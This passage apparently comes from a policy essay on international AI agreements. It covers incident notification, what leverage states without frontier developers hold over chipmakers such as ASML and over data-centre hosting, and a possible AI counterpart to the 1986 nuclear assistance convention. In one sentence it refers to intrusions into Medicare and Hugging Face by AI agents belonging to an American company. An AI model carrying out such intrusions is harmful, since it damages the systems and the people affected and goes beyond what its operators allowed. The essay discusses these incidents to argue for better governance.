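Their objections are strongest against strict limits on training, where a state that cheated successfully might gain a lasting lead. They apply much less to an emergency line or incident reports. If China hid an accident, it would still gain no lead from American reports, as long as they left out sensitive technical detail. Denying China chips also would not have prevented the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions, because the agents in both cases belonged to an American company.

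### What states without frontier developers can obtain

States that cannot build frontier models may still control something the builders need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. According to the Egyptian site Elbalad, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement in November 2026 supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the UN, and agreed to keep talking about export controls. The Dutch minister also rejected an American bill to tighten export controls on chip-making equipment, and insisted that the Netherlands makes such decisions itself.

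Countries that host rented data centres could require operators to identify large customers and keep records. They could also offer inspectors access that neither the United States nor China would grant at home. Malaysia, for example, would have more influence this way than by building a modest national model. But a single host that set strict terms might lose the business to a neighbour, so hosts would have to agree on common terms.

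For Kenya or Costa Rica, incident notification is probably the most useful of the four kinds of agreement. It requires no expertise in training models, and a warning helps most when a country would not have noticed the intrusion itself. The bilateral US-China channel does not help them, because neither power has promised to pass warnings on. A regional group could make such warnings a condition of access to its market, using much of the wording of the 1986 convention.

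A second convention, adopted on the same day in 1986, lets a country ask the IAEA and other members for help after a nuclear accident, wherever the accident began. A similar convention for AI could help get investigators, spare computers and people who know the model to a hospital in Nairobi, for example, before the legal dispute over who should pay was settled.
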